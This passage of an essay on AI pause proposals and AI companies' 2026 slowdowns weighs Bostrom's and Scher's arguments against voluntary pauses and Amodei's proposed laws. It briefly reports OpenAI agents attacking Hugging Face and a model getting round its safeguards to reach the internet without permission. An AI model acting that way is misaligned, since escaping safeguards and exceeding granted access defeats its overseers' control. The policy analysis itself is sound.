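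That answer weakens the case for their own plan. They warned that the same problem would arise once AI could do much of the work of developing AI. Scientific American reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. Although writing code isn't the same as running a research programme, a treaty that mainly limits training looks harder to defend now than it did in 2025.

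A pause could also drive work underground or into the military. If a law exempted national security, for example, AI work might shift to military projects, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less democratic oversight. This is plausible given a report, relayed in CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. Bostrom allows that an international ban covering every new frontier system might avoid this problem if inspectors could verify compliance. Scher and colleagues would therefore enable the United States and China to check each other's compliance, but they admit that secret state projects could still defeat the treaty.

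A pause could also be dangerous because unused computing power and better algorithms might build up. If algorithms improved threefold each year during a five-year pause, a company could by the end get about 240 times as much out of the same chips. AI might then advance explosively, before the world had had a chance to get used to weaker systems. The ban on research is meant to keep algorithms from improving during the pause, but it wouldn't keep chips from accumulating, because factories could go on making them for permitted uses.

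Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. Destroying them would also make any hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips could be the most powerful AI project on Earth if everyone else had dismantled theirs, but it would be minor if large lawful projects still existed.

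Bostrom also fears that a pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to a swimmer who decides to get into cold water but waits another minute each time she reaches the edge. The people in charge of a pause could do the same for years, particularly if they were neither old nor ill and so had little to lose by waiting. A strict global ban makes this more likely because development cannot continue anywhere else.

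The conditions in the draft treaty would give future leaders a goal but no deadline for deciding. More's proactionary principle suggests a partial remedy, since it requires a trigger for reviewing any restriction. Governments could agree to vote every two years on whether to keep waiting, after considering the evidence on safety and the number of deaths. They might still vote to wait every time, but they would have to do so openly.

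Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips, monitor training and watch researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because whoever builds an aligned superintelligence, perhaps only one to ten people, could end up ruling the world. This is a strong case against leaving the companies alone but a weaker one for their treaty, because Plan A would also try to spread power widely, without a decades-long halt in development.

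Bostrom's other worries are more political. A pause could cause a recession and make people fight over what was left. The campaign for it could turn some supporters violent, or persuade governments that AI was so important that they had to get it first. If campaigners failed and no catastrophe followed, people might stop listening to them. That last fear looks exaggerated after 2023, since the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slowdown in 2026.

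### What the companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, and the publication Transformer titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic's reasoning was close to Bostrom's, because a company can't use a lead to slow down if it doesn't have one. But if every company reasons this way, none of them will pause when the race is closest.

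According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned run of one kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said that month that it had halted some security tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wrote that the industry seemed "sort of paused" and compared it to a motor race under a caution flag. Drivers may not overtake under a caution flag, but the AI companies, as Siegler pointed out, had no formal agreement.

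People were already talking about "pacing the frontier", also the name of an open letter, when Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase on 12 September. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow down enough for work on risk to keep up, although progress would "still seem fast". He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry regulate the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

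Later that month, OpenAI halted training of its most powerful models after one got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that it had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A halt in training needn't stop new products, though. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The same page links to a report that the company had launched GPT-6 Cyber by 6 November.

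On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It includes commitments on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An auditor could help reveal whether a company that claimed to have paused really had. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

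Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It had moved pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress on safety is too slow.

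The company also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

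### How much the companies gave up

So companies will voluntarily stop some of their work for weeks at a time. OpenAI's pauses followed failures that had already alarmed the public, and Anthropic's later delay is the best evidence that a company might stop before something goes wrong. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Anthropic's smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the lost time.

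Not everyone joined in. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Anthropic, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company makes its money selling AI chips, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down at all. Bostrom would expect a voluntary pause to be short under these conditions.

Six weeks is also short compared with the pauses of months or a few years that are often optimal in Bostrom's model once AGI exists. If researchers remove 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, six weeks of work would cut a 20 per cent risk to about 19.8 per cent. Moving so many engineers to safety could cut it further. But Anthropic stopped before it had anything it called AGI, and Bostrom thinks time is most valuable once researchers have the finished system to study.

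The delay may not have cost Anthropic much. It had listed its shares on 19 November, and UA.News reports that they rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, though other news that day may have helped. The same article quotes Semafor's Reed Albergotti, who thinks slower development suits the laboratories because each new model costs so much more than the last. If he is right, the companies have shown only that they will slow down when they can afford to. They may behave differently when a rival is about to build AGI and a delay could cost them their entire investment.

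In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, and that its example encourages others both to race and to be careful. He thinks even the best current safety practices are "woefully inadequate". A commenter on StanislavKrym's post was more impressed and pointed out that moving researchers away from improving the models is a sacrifice. These judgments are compatible, since a company can make real sacrifices that are still much too small.

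Transhumanists also disagreed about whether the world should slow down. Buterin thought slower construction of data centres was probably good. Musk posted in September that Amodei was right, but within a month he described superintelligence among the stars as a success for its "biological bootloader". More claimed in January that only a global authoritarian regime could enforce a ban. Two companies did stop for a few weeks that year without such a regime, but they wanted to stop, and a ban would also have to work on companies that didn't want to.

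### What a law would add

Amodei now says that voluntary measures aren't enough, because a single company that ignores them could endanger everyone. He still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside each leading company, and to let regulators block dangerous training.

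He also wants a legal speed limit. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. If AI systems could design and train their successors in 30 days, there could be twelve new generations in a year without a limit. A 90-day wait would allow only three, while Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow about eight. The limit would hardly affect a company that took two years over each model, so it would slow development most when development is fastest. But it would not limit how much each new model improves on the last.

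For other dangers, Amodei prefers to block models that pass certain thresholds of capability without matching improvements in safety. He leaves a regulator to set the thresholds, which doesn't answer Bostrom's doubt about whether anyone can specify them. OpenAI made a similar proposal on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted to limit how far AI could exceed human intelligence and to raise the limit as safety methods improved. They suggested tracking a model's ability by how well it predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate this in different ways. Altman and Brockman didn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the limit, although OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

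Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complains that rules only the largest companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competitors. Officials can misuse such powers. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, and CFR notes that the department cited only undefined security concerns. The order shows how quickly a government can restrict an AI company, and why a law should require the government to give reasons that a court can check.

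The complaint about protecting large companies is less convincing here, because Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier. But he doesn't say where the frontier begins, and critics had new reason for suspicion in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting leaked. An Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state rules. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight, which is harder when the public is paying attention.

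A law requiring all AI companies to slow down would avoid an antitrust problem that they can't solve themselves. If competitors agree among themselves to slow down, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. But there may not be much time. In November the AI Futures Project's forecasters said that an intelligence explosion now looked likely in 2027, three years before superintelligence arrives in the no-deal version of their scenario.

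How long a pause can last depends on the fastest developer outside it. A company that stops alone has a few months at most. If all American companies stopped, Chinese companies would catch up in six to twelve months, judging by Amodei's figures. Scher and colleagues estimate about six months. If China stopped as well, they think the next country would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

A pause of a year or two would therefore probably need China's participation, but not the whole world's. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres were idle. That would be much easier to check and to end than a ban on research. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents, but they did not agree to let inspectors into each other's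 data centres.
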